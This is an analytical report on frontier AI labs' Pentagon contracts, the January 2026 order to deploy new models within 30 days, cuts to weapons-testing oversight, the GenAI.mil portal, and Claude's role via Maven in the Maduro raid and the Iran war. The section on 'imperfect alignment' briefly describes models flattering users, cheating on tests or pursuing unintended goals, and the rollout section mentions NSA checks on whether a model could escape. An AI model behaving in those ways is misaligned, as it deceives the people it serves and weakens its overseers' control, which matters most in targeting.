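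The public policy soon became a poor guide to the actual terms. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), dated March, still says that the exceptions apply only to Level 2 models and that the ban on malicious cyber operations remains. Yet the Pentagon's terms had allowed offensive cyber operations since at least January. Anthropic may not consider an authorised military operation "malicious", but the page doesn't say whether it does.

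Anthropic reached the military through companies that already sold to it. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that on November 7, 2024, Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to intelligence and defence agencies. Claude was already running in Palantir's level 6 (secret) environment, according to The Decoder. In Business Wire's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS*, Anthropic's head of sales says the tools will improve intelligence analysis and help officials make decisions. Anthropic's general policy still barred battlefield management.

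Three days earlier, Meta had announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that Llama, its family of open-weight models, was available to US agencies working on national security, including defence, and to their contractors. Llama's acceptable use policy had prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave both competition and patriotism as reasons for the decision. He wanted American open models to "excel and succeed over models from China and elsewhere", and said that Meta owed its success partly to American values, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*. The announcement came just after news that Chinese military researchers had built on Llama, and Gizmodo's headline connected the two.

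Anyone can download Llama, so Meta's policy had never physically stopped an army from using it, but the change mattered to contractors that respect licences. One of them, Scale AI, had already adapted Llama 3 into "Defense Llama", which can help plan military operations and analyse an adversary's weaknesses, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. Meta later extended access to more countries in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025), which also describes its work with the weapons maker Anduril on wearable displays for soldiers.

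Google was the last to change its policy. In 2018, after staff protested against its work on Project Maven, it had promised not to pursue weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance that broke international norms. In February 2025 it replaced these commitments with a promise of appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. OpenAI had written almost the same sentence four months earlier, with "fairness" in place of "equality". By 2025 this was the industry's standard justification, so it is weak evidence of any one company's motives.

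### The 2025 agreements

The Pentagon signed a deal with OpenAI in June 2025. On July 14, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office listed that deal with new ones for Anthropic, Google and xAI in *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). Each was worth up to $200 million. The labs were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out several steps of a task by itself. The office also wanted the companies to understand national security needs better. It called its approach "commercial-first", meaning it would adopt existing products where it could.

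The announcement did not say which missions the work would support (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). xAI responded with a product line called Grok for Government. Shortly before, an update had caused Grok to produce racist and antisemitic comments and call itself "MechaHitler". Officials may have chosen xAI before that happened, but they did not delay the announcement.

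Each deal is an "other transaction agreement" for a prototype. Congress created these agreements so that agencies could buy research and prototypes without following the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary government purchases. They suit companies that have never sold to the military. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, the law also lets it award a production contract, which can be much larger, without another competition.

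The same freedom makes these agreements hard to track. According to Poulson, they do not have to appear on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site. An expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that they reduce bureaucracy but are ideal for sweetheart deals. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, questions whether even the Pentagon has enough data on many proprietary systems to monitor their performance.

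Headlines about a "$200 million contract" gave the ceiling, which is the most the Pentagon may spend, not an amount it was obliged to pay. It committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. HigherGov's entry for the OpenAI agreement, *HQ08832590012*, last updated in March 2026, shows that the Pentagon had extended the end date by a year, to June 2027, and raised the committed sum by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The entry may omit later or classified amendments, so it does not establish what OpenAI has earned in total.

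### What the released contracts contain

Much of the detail became public only in September 2026. The Intercept, which is also suing OpenAI over copyright, obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a freedom of information lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a much closer relationship between the companies and the Pentagon than a software sale would involve.

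The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The Pentagon could give them test datasets, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". In return, the companies would comment on its AI strategy and brief officials on how their models performed and how they expected the technology to develop. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies would take part in tabletop exercises, which rehearse a crisis on paper. Google would also lead seminars on responsible AI and report on how adversaries use the technology.

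The phrase about development and release matters most for speed because it creates a formal way for military needs to influence what a lab builds and when the lab releases it. However, the contracts describe what the parties may share, and the released pages do not show that a briefing ever changed a release date.

In another clause, which could favour caution, the labs promised "risk forecasting" exercises to warn the Pentagon about dangers from coming models. Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this creates a conflict of interest, because companies would be judging the risks of their own products. She would prefer independent assessment. Her objection is strong where the Pentagon has no other source of advice. But a lab often knows about a new model's abilities months before any outsider can test it, so its early warnings would still be useful alongside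 independent checks.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, argued that the contracts cast doubt on the labs' stated limits, because all four labs agreed to refine models for areas that included "autonomous systems". But that term covers much besides weapons, including supply vehicles and software agents. The contracts are therefore better evidence of how closely the labs work with the military than that the labs broke their promises.

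As the project grew, new versions of the contracts added work for the labs, but the government blacked out the descriptions of that work, citing military secrecy and commercial confidentiality. In OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026, which covers classified networks, it also blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section and the text on testing and refining OpenAI's national security models. An earlier version of that text called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that version was a draft and that it rejected the phrase, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The released documents for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but the government had not yet handed over their agreements for classified networks. The public can therefore see the labs' general promises but not how anyone would check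 a model's behaviour in use.

### Money, influence, patriotism or rivalry

The full $200 million, spread over two years, would be $100 million a year. Anthropic said that its annualised revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, passed $5 billion in August 2025 and reached $14 billion in February 2026. OpenAI said its annualised revenue was more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, and Google's parent company took in more than $400 billion that year.

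| Company | Yearly revenue | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | $5 billion | 2% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $14 billion | 0.7% |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $20 billion | 0.5% |
| Google's parent, 2025 | $400 billion | 0.025% |

For OpenAI, that is less than two days' sales, even if the Pentagon spends the full amount. It would have been a large sum only for xAI, whose AI sales in 2025 were probably in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

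The prospect of later money is a better explanation, since a lab that expected the defence market to grow had good reason to accept a small first contract. According to Fortune (2024), the Pentagon awarded about $670 million in AI contracts to 323 companies between late 2022 and late 2024. The ceilings on the four labs' contracts alone total $800 million. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that nine AI firms with defence business, chosen for their links to the Pentagon's AI office, had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for them in a single fiscal year.

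Rivalry between the labs could explain why four companies made five moves toward military work in 13 months. *The new 'land grab' for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) described the military market as a rush. But Anthropic and Palantir must have negotiated their partnership before Meta's announcement, since Claude was running on Palantir's secret system within days of that announcement. The labs may also have been responding to the same developments, such as better models, the White House memorandum and growing interest from agencies. Companies that moved later also lost little. Google changed its policy 13 months after OpenAI and got the same contract ceiling, as did xAI, a newcomer to defence.

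The equal ceilings also suggest that the Pentagon was not yet using contracts to make the labs drop their limits. Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare when it received its $200 million agreement, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon did not then regard Anthropic's restrictions as a security risk. The Pentagon did not begin pressing for change until the autumn, when it demanded "all lawful uses".

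Patriotism is harder to test as a motive. Executives may sincerely believe that democracies need the best AI, but the belief is also convenient for a company that wants government customers. Meta's case is the most ambiguous, because it needed to repair its reputation after the news about Llama and the Chinese military. The documents offer firmer support for influence as a motive. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it wanted to help set the norms for military AI, and the contracts gave all four labs regular access to the officials who write the Pentagon's strategy. On this evidence, influence and the hope of later business explain the change best. Fear of rivals probably affected the timing, and the money on offer in 2025 mattered least.

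### How early the convergence was

Commercial and military AI came together in 2024 and 2025, while the technology was still new, in what could be called "early convergence". Whether that label fits depends on what counts as military use and which older technology AI is compared with.

| Technology | Commercial release | Step in military use | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud | 2006 | Pentagon-wide cloud contracts, December 2022 | 16 years |
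| Windows 10 | July 2015 | Order to move the whole Pentagon to it, February 2016 | 7 months |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | Defense Llama, by November 2024 | At most 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | Palantir's level 6 environment, November 2024 | 5 months |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | GenAI.mil, August 2026 | 3 years 9 months |

The labs' arrival was very fast compared with that of cloud computing but ordinary compared with that of Windows 10, although AI models, unlike an operating system, can summarise intelligence and propose plans. Staff waited a long time for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, though some could use commercial models earlier through the Army's own portal. The description is therefore fair for the labs' policies and for a few users' access on classified systems, but it exaggerates how soon most of the Pentagon had the tools.

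The gaps were also short partly because the suppliers had to change little in their models. Scale AI gave Llama extra training, but the Claude models that reached Palantir's secret system in November 2024 were versions Anthropic already sold to the public. Claude Gov did not go into use until March 2025, so for the first months analysts handling secret material relied on a model that Anthropic had designed and tested mainly for civilian work.

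## The Pentagon's January 2026 order to deploy new models within 30 days

By the end of 2025 the labs had opened their models to military work, but the Pentagon still took many months to get a new model to its staff. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put the latest models into use within 30 days of their public release. The order is in a six-page Department of War memo (2026) that sets out an AI strategy for the whole military. Two related memos came out the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's note for defence contractors. Hegseth presented the strategy three days later at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas.

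Deploying new models within 30 days would be a very large change. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that Microsoft once needed 18 months to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available on its top secret government cloud.

### What Hegseth ordered

| Order | Deadline or frequency | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release | No start date | Digital and AI office |
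| Report on the speed of deployment | Monthly | Digital and AI office |
| Hold a "Barrier Removal Board" | Monthly | Under secretary for research and engineering |
| Set benchmarks for models' objectivity | 90 days (April 9) | Digital and AI office |
| Put "any lawful use" wording in every AI contract | 180 days (July 8) | Under secretary for acquisition |
| Have users give a first demonstration of each of seven flagship projects | Six months (July 9) | Project leaders |

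Hegseth made the 30-day target a "primary procurement criterion" for future models, so a supplier that delivers slowly could lose business. The 30 days start when a lab releases a model to the public, so the target puts pressure on the work after release and does not directly shorten the lab's own tests before it. A lab that trains a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, would have a month to train it, test it and get it through the Pentagon's security reviews. The safest way to meet the target is probably to give officials the model before its public release, so that the reviews can start early.

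To support the target, the digital and AI office has to report each month on how quickly the flagship projects deploy their tools, and to measure how much people use AI systems and how much the systems help. The Pentagon will rely "principally" on the results for use and helpfulness to decide which systems get more money and which to retire. The memo does not list a count of errors or accidents among the measures, although the office could define one of them, "mission impact", to include these. Hegseth also told the Pentagon's cost office to review the funding of military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

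The memo lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, security authorisation, certification, contracting and hiring. The board can waive any requirement that is not in statute. That power could matter a great deal for AI, because many of the rules on testing it are the Pentagon's own. For example, the 2023 version of its directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing as a matter of policy, not law. In his speech, published by the War Department, Hegseth said that barriers such as testing would now count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". On that view, a tester who delays a system endangers troops and has to justify the delay.

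The Pentagon had been asking Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude since the autumn of 2025, and the memo's "any lawful use" clause made that demand a rule for every contract. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The clause does not address refusals that come from a model's training, but Hegseth dealt with those in the speech, where he ruled out models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

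OpenAI adopted similar language within a month. Its February 9 announcement, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, described the company's safeguards on the portal as "supporting all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to adopt such language, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

It is unclear whether the acquisition office had standard wording ready by July 8. An undated legal commentary on LexBlog describes the clause as not yet public. The Pentagon issued AI contract templates in October, but The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) describes them as covering political neutrality, which a presidential order had required. Officials did not need a template to make the demand, since the agreements the Pentagon announced with eight companies in May were already "for lawful operational use".

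### What "imperfect alignment" may mean

Hegseth justified the hurry by writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment in the memo, and the word could mean two quite different things.

AI researchers call a model aligned if it tries to do what its developers and users intend. An imperfectly aligned model might flatter its user, cheat on a test or pursue a goal that nobody gave it. One of the flagship projects, Agent Network, is meant to produce AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. If Hegseth meant alignment in the researchers' sense, he was telling officials to accept some risk that agents like these would behave in unintended ways.

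Managers, however, use "alignment" to mean agreement between offices. Hegseth uses the verb "align" twice elsewhere in the memo, both times about policies that should match one another. He also tells staff to treat "equities", Washington's word for each office's stake in a decision, as they would in wartime. On this reading, he wanted officials to go ahead before every office had agreed.

The sentence comes just after a call to measure adoption rates and just before the order for speed metrics, which fits the second meaning slightly better. People who work on AI would still tend to read it with the first meaning, possibly including the officials who have to carry out the order. The two readings also lead to similar results, because some of the offices whose agreement Hegseth did not want to wait for do the testing that would show the Pentagon that a model was misaligned.

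The memo's claim is plausible only for some tools. A chatbot that drafts travel forms does little harm if it is faulty, and every month without it wastes staff time. A faulty agent that helps choose targets could get people killed. The memo covers both kinds of tool in one sentence and gives no evidence about the size of either risk.

### What testing involves

Military test and evaluation includes several kinds of check. In developmental testing, engineers find out whether a system meets its specifications while they can still change the design. Live-fire testing shows whether a weapon destroys its target and whether a vehicle protects its crew. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions. The purpose, as POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains, is to learn whether a weapon is useful in combat, since one that meets every specification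 may still not be. (POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, is a watchdog group that opposed the cuts.)

An operational test of an AI tool that summarises intelligence reports might give tired analysts a mix of good and bad summaries and count how many of the bad ones they notice. A model's score on a public benchmark can't replace this test, because the test's result depends on the analysts as much as on the model.

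These tests have no standard length. The F-35 fighter's formal operational test ran from December 2018 to September 2023, while testers can check a small software update in days. Frontier models are complicated enough to need long tests, but a lab may replace a model before its test is over.

In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon's weapons programmes test in short, repeated rounds, involve testers from the start, use digital replicas of systems and collect users' opinions throughout. Changes like these could save time without weakening the tests. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had not acted on any of them, according to a letter from Democratic lawmakers published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

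### Cuts to the test office

Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983. The M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests, so Congress wanted someone other than their sponsors to judge whether weapons worked. The armed services run most of the tests, and the office oversees them and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress.

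On May 27, 2025, seven months before the AI strategy, Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He expected the change to save $300 million a year.

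Estimates of the size of the cut differ because they start from different figures. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 staff before the order, 82 of them civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that GAO counted 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. The cut therefore removed 63% of civilian staff by the official's count and 76% of authorised civilian posts by GAO's. The office has since regained some posts. The division figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published on June 30, add up to 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026. The team that assesses cybersecurity fell from ten posts to five, then rose to nine.

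In the same audit, GAO found that the cuts streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee testing. The remaining staff had more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to a central store of test data for about two months when Hegseth ended the office's contractor support. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, although GAO attributes that to several factors.

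Oversight is particularly thin for programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track that lets the services skip some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Its staff worried that the services would use the fast track to avoid legally required tests.

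GAO's most serious warning, that troops may receive weapons with undocumented faults, relied on those staff. They had an obvious interest in a bigger office, but they also knew better than anyone what they no longer had time to check. At the time of the cuts, former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) were less worried. They thought the Pentagon might get poorer second opinions on its weapons without any effect on safety. Outsiders now have less information to judge by, because by the end of July 2026 the office had taken its unclassified annual reports off its website. The Office of Senator Warren lists this among the lawmakers' complaints.

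Hegseth's stated reasons for these cuts were cost and speed across all weapons, so the AI race does not explain them well. The Pentagon has acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the White House's cost-cutting team, was involved in the internal review. The cuts have a limited effect on chatbots because the office mainly oversees large weapons programmes, and the labs' 2025 contracts, capped at $200 million each, were probably too small to qualify for oversight based on cost. The cuts matter more for weapons and targeting systems with built-in AI.

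The Pentagon also had few staff working on responsible AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) covers a second GAO audit, which found that the Pentagon's digital and AI office had filled three of the ten posts in its responsible AI division by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised under Michael. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were incomplete.

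This problem predates the January order. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the military stopped meeting in late 2024, before Hegseth took office, and did not meet again until August 2025. Officials blamed the gap on other work, including guidance on generative AI. But the strategy added deadlines for deployment and none for filling these posts. A later government requirement to test military AI would need people to carry it out.

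### GenAI.mil and the 30-day target

GenAI.mil, one of the seven flagship projects, gives the best public evidence of whether the order made a difference. The portal opened on December 9, 2025, with a government version of Google's Gemini. The Department of War had approved it for impact level 5.

GenAI.mil attracted users quickly. Karen Dahut, Google's head of public sector sales, said that 500,000 people had used the portal within a week and 1 million within a month, and the Pentagon counted 1.3 million active users by late April, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). The figure was 1.7 million in early July and the same on August 31, out of a workforce of more than 3 million. In September the Pentagon's top AI officer said that more than 2 million people had used it in a single week, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than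 2 million users in one week* (2026). The jump may reflect the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok, but the earlier figures seem to count everyone who had ever logged in, so they are hard to compare with a weekly total.

Staff were under a good deal of pressure from above to use the tools, though the Pentagon's chief data officer, Gavin Kliger, called the growth "organic" and said that staff were free to choose how they used them. Hegseth had emailed the whole workforce to say that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day", as quoted in Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The Navy told its commands to move to GenAI.mil by April 30, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). User numbers are a poor measure of a tool's value when staff have been told to use it, yet the memo makes usage one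 of the main grounds for funding.

Some of the reported benefits are more persuasive. The Pentagon told Congress in May that nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used the portal to produce a complete order for a military exercise in six weeks, work that would normally take a much larger staff six to nine months. This is the Pentagon's own account of one case, and it does not compare the order's quality with that of orders produced the usual way.

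New models arrived much more slowly than new users.

| Model or service | Starting point | Full arrival on GenAI.mil | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Commercial release, February 2026 | April 2026 | 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 | On a government cloud by June 2026 | August 31, 2026 | At least 2 months |
| ChatGPT | Announced agreement, February 9, 2026 | August 31, 2026 | 203 days |
| Grok | Agreement, December 2025 | August 31, 2026 | About 8 months |

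The last two rows are only a rough guide, because the 30 days run from a model's release, not from an agreement to supply it. They do show how far off officials' expectations were. The February announcement gave no date for ChatGPT, according to an article carried by JTNC, a Pentagon networking office. OpenAI's June forecast was about two months too early. Hegseth had promised in January that Grok would go live "later this month", but it was seven months late.

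The GPT-5.4 row is a fairer test. Konkel and Kelley reported that federal agencies could already use the model through Amazon in June, so it was at least two months old when Pentagon staff received it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 by then, and a person familiar with the company's work told Vincent that it would reach the portal "soon".

Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the 30-day target. According to Salcedo (2026), in *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*, the Pentagon announced the model on April 27, and Dahut said GenAI.mil's users got it eight weeks after commercial customers. Some of those users had already had a preview version for several weeks. If a preview counts as deployment, which is unclear from the memo, Google may have met the target or only just missed it.

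Dahut attributed Google's speed to the design of its government cloud. Google uses software to separate government data from other customers' data, whereas some competitors use separate data centres. She said this lets Google get commercial products approved faster. She was promoting Google's product, but the explanation makes sense. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also an upgrade to a service already on the portal, while OpenAI had to add a new one.

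Preparing that service took months. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), work on a version for sensitive information began in February. A former defence official who took part in such tests called the process "arduous". Engineers have to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, gather data and anticipate what people will ask. DISA builds the environment, while the National Security Agency checks whether attackers could break in or the model could escape.

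The Pentagon evidently kept these security checks, even though its own target had passed and Hegseth had called authorisations a blocker. It has instead looked for ways to speed them up, and by July it was testing AI agents that could do some of the authorisation paperwork, as Edwards reported in *Cameron Stanley* (2026). This could save time with little loss of safety if people still examine the systems themselves, but it would be riskier if they came to rely on the agents' paperwork.

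DefenseScoop reported that after GenAI.mil launched in December, users and experts raised concerns about leaked data and an apparent lack of rigorous training and evaluation before Hegseth told almost everyone to use the portal. The stakes are lower than they would be on a classified network, because Pentagon and OpenAI officials have said they do not want to use the portal's models for combat. The slow rollout is therefore weak evidence about how carefully the Pentagon treats AI for military operations.

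### What users complain about

The portal had a mixed reception from the start. "We have a lot of work to do," one official told Vincent in September 2026. The official said that the portal had no API, the connection that lets other software use a model, and that they could not use GenAI.mil inside an email inbox.

Silas Schaeffer, a contractor who works for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a different account in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*. He wrote that GenAI.mil did have an API, though connections often failed. He had built an agent that wrote him a news briefing every morning, but it could not email the briefing to him or his team. The portal could not produce spreadsheets, so people copied out the text and built their own. It also did not retain information between conversations, perhaps for security reasons. The two accounts may differ because staff had different levels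 of access, or because some did not know about features they had.

A newer model would fix few of these problems. Schaeffer was writing after the upgrade to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and most of his complaints concerned the software around the model. If the portal cannot export a spreadsheet, replacing the model every 30 days will not add that feature. The target could even make things worse by taking engineers away from repairing basic features to work on upgrades.

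### The danger of old models

The Pentagon argues that delay also puts troops at risk. Michael has said that the Pentagon had "historically not deployed AI to its full potential", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. He gave a more specific reason to hurry in September, when he told Vincent and other reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake and that troops would be worse off if that model fell behind. The Pentagon's top AI officer made the argument more broadly that month, answering calls for slower AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

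This argument is probably strongest in cyber defence. Once a lab releases a model that is better at finding software flaws, attackers can use it, and a defender with last year's model may miss flaws that the attackers find. Old models also tend to make more mistakes, which can cause harm in ordinary office work. If the approved tools are poor enough, staff may be tempted to put official work into commercial models at home, where the Pentagon has no control over the data.

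But a newer model may score higher overall and still be worse at some tasks, such as reading a particular kind of report. The Pentagon can only know whether an upgrade will help its troops by testing the old and new models on military tasks. Concern about outdated models is therefore a reason to hire more testers and give them early access, and it weakens the case for treating their work as a blocker.

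One order in the memo could make fast upgrades safer. Hegseth told programme managers to buy AI systems with interchangeable parts, so that they could replace components at the pace of the commercial market. He wanted this for speed, but the same design would let an operator go back to the old model if the new one failed.

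## Frontier models in military operations

Some officers were already using the Maven Smart System, which contained Claude, to plan air strikes while most Pentagon staff were still waiting for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. Maven supported the American war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Claude also had some part in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Public evidence of what Claude did is incomplete, and there is even less evidence of how reliable it was.

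### From sensor data to a proposed target

Maven puts intelligence and targeting work on a single map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes the steps. The software first collects satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, then draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and analysts check the labels. When a user selects a target, Maven ranks the aircraft and other forces that could strike it, using factors such as distance, fuel and time. The user can order the strike and watch the result in the same system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's top AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work had once needed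 eight or nine separate systems.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the longer military procedure that the software fits into. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with weapons, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff issue orders to units. Maven shortens some of these steps, but Pentagon policy still requires a person to select every target.

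Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects Maven to a language model, which was Claude from late 2024 until the Pentagon replaced it in 2026. The model lets officers question the system in ordinary language, which opened Maven to many more users, according to Al-Monitor (2026). It can also search documents, look for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections and suggest courses of action. An intelligence official quoted by CSIS said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

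Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. Defense One describes it as an add-on that helps people use Maven's other parts and does not recommend targets. The New York Times (2026) similarly reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. A Washington Post report, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, said that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets. The difference may matter less than it seems, because a summary of the evidence about a site can also sway an officer.

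Several systems overlap inside Maven because of its history. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, because it had far more footage than analysts could watch. Palantir became the main contractor after Google withdrew in 2018. In 2022 the Pentagon split the work between its digital and AI office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handled imagery. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, when the system had more than 20,000 users. CSIS estimates it had about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

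### The capture of Maduro

The Wall Street Journal reported on February 13, 2026 that the military had used Claude in the Maduro operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two sources of its own who said the military used Claude both to prepare for the raid and during it.

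Neither report established what Claude did. The military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence and may have done the same in Venezuela, but that is a guess. Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation. A senior official complained to Axios that the company had asked whether its software was involved, but Anthropic denied having asked.

No Americans died in the raid, but Cuba and Venezuela each said that dozens of their soldiers and security personnel were killed. Nobody outside the government knows whether Claude's work made any difference, so the raid's success is not evidence that Claude is reliable.

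### The war with Iran

The evidence on Iran is better, though much of it is also anonymous. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) cites five people who said that both American and Israeli forces were using Maven. The Post reported that, during the planning, the American version suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Without naming Claude, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said on the record that "a variety of advanced AI tools" had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

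American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran and 5,500 by March 11. The White House counted more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. CSIS says in its explainer that the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven.

These figures count targets struck, not targets AI proposed. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, the first day's strikes drew on a target list CENTCOM had kept for years. The Post's sources said planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and that many of the sites came from Israeli intelligence. It is unclear how many targets Maven suggested, what Claude contributed to those suggestions, or how many of them officers rejected. The number rejected would be especially useful, though a very low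 rejection rate could mean either that the suggestions were good or that nobody had time to question them.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported at least 175. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another that day, which killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd, were war crimes. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by then.

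The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian naval base. Satellite images examined by the Post show a wall separating it from the base from 2015, its own entrances soon after, and an outdoor play area by 2017. American targeting records still described the site as military. At least one analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

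*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They said that the intelligence was out of date and that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time to check targets. They also said that the Pentagon had cut the units that work to protect civilians, which never reviewed the site, and that staff relied too much on AI. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

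This evidence links the error to how people used AI, but not to a false statement by a model. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. A former senior defence official told the Post that the site was probably already on a target list. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site. Both accounts could be true, because software that ranks entries from an outdated database will sometimes recommend an outdated entry. None of these accounts identifies Claude as a cause.

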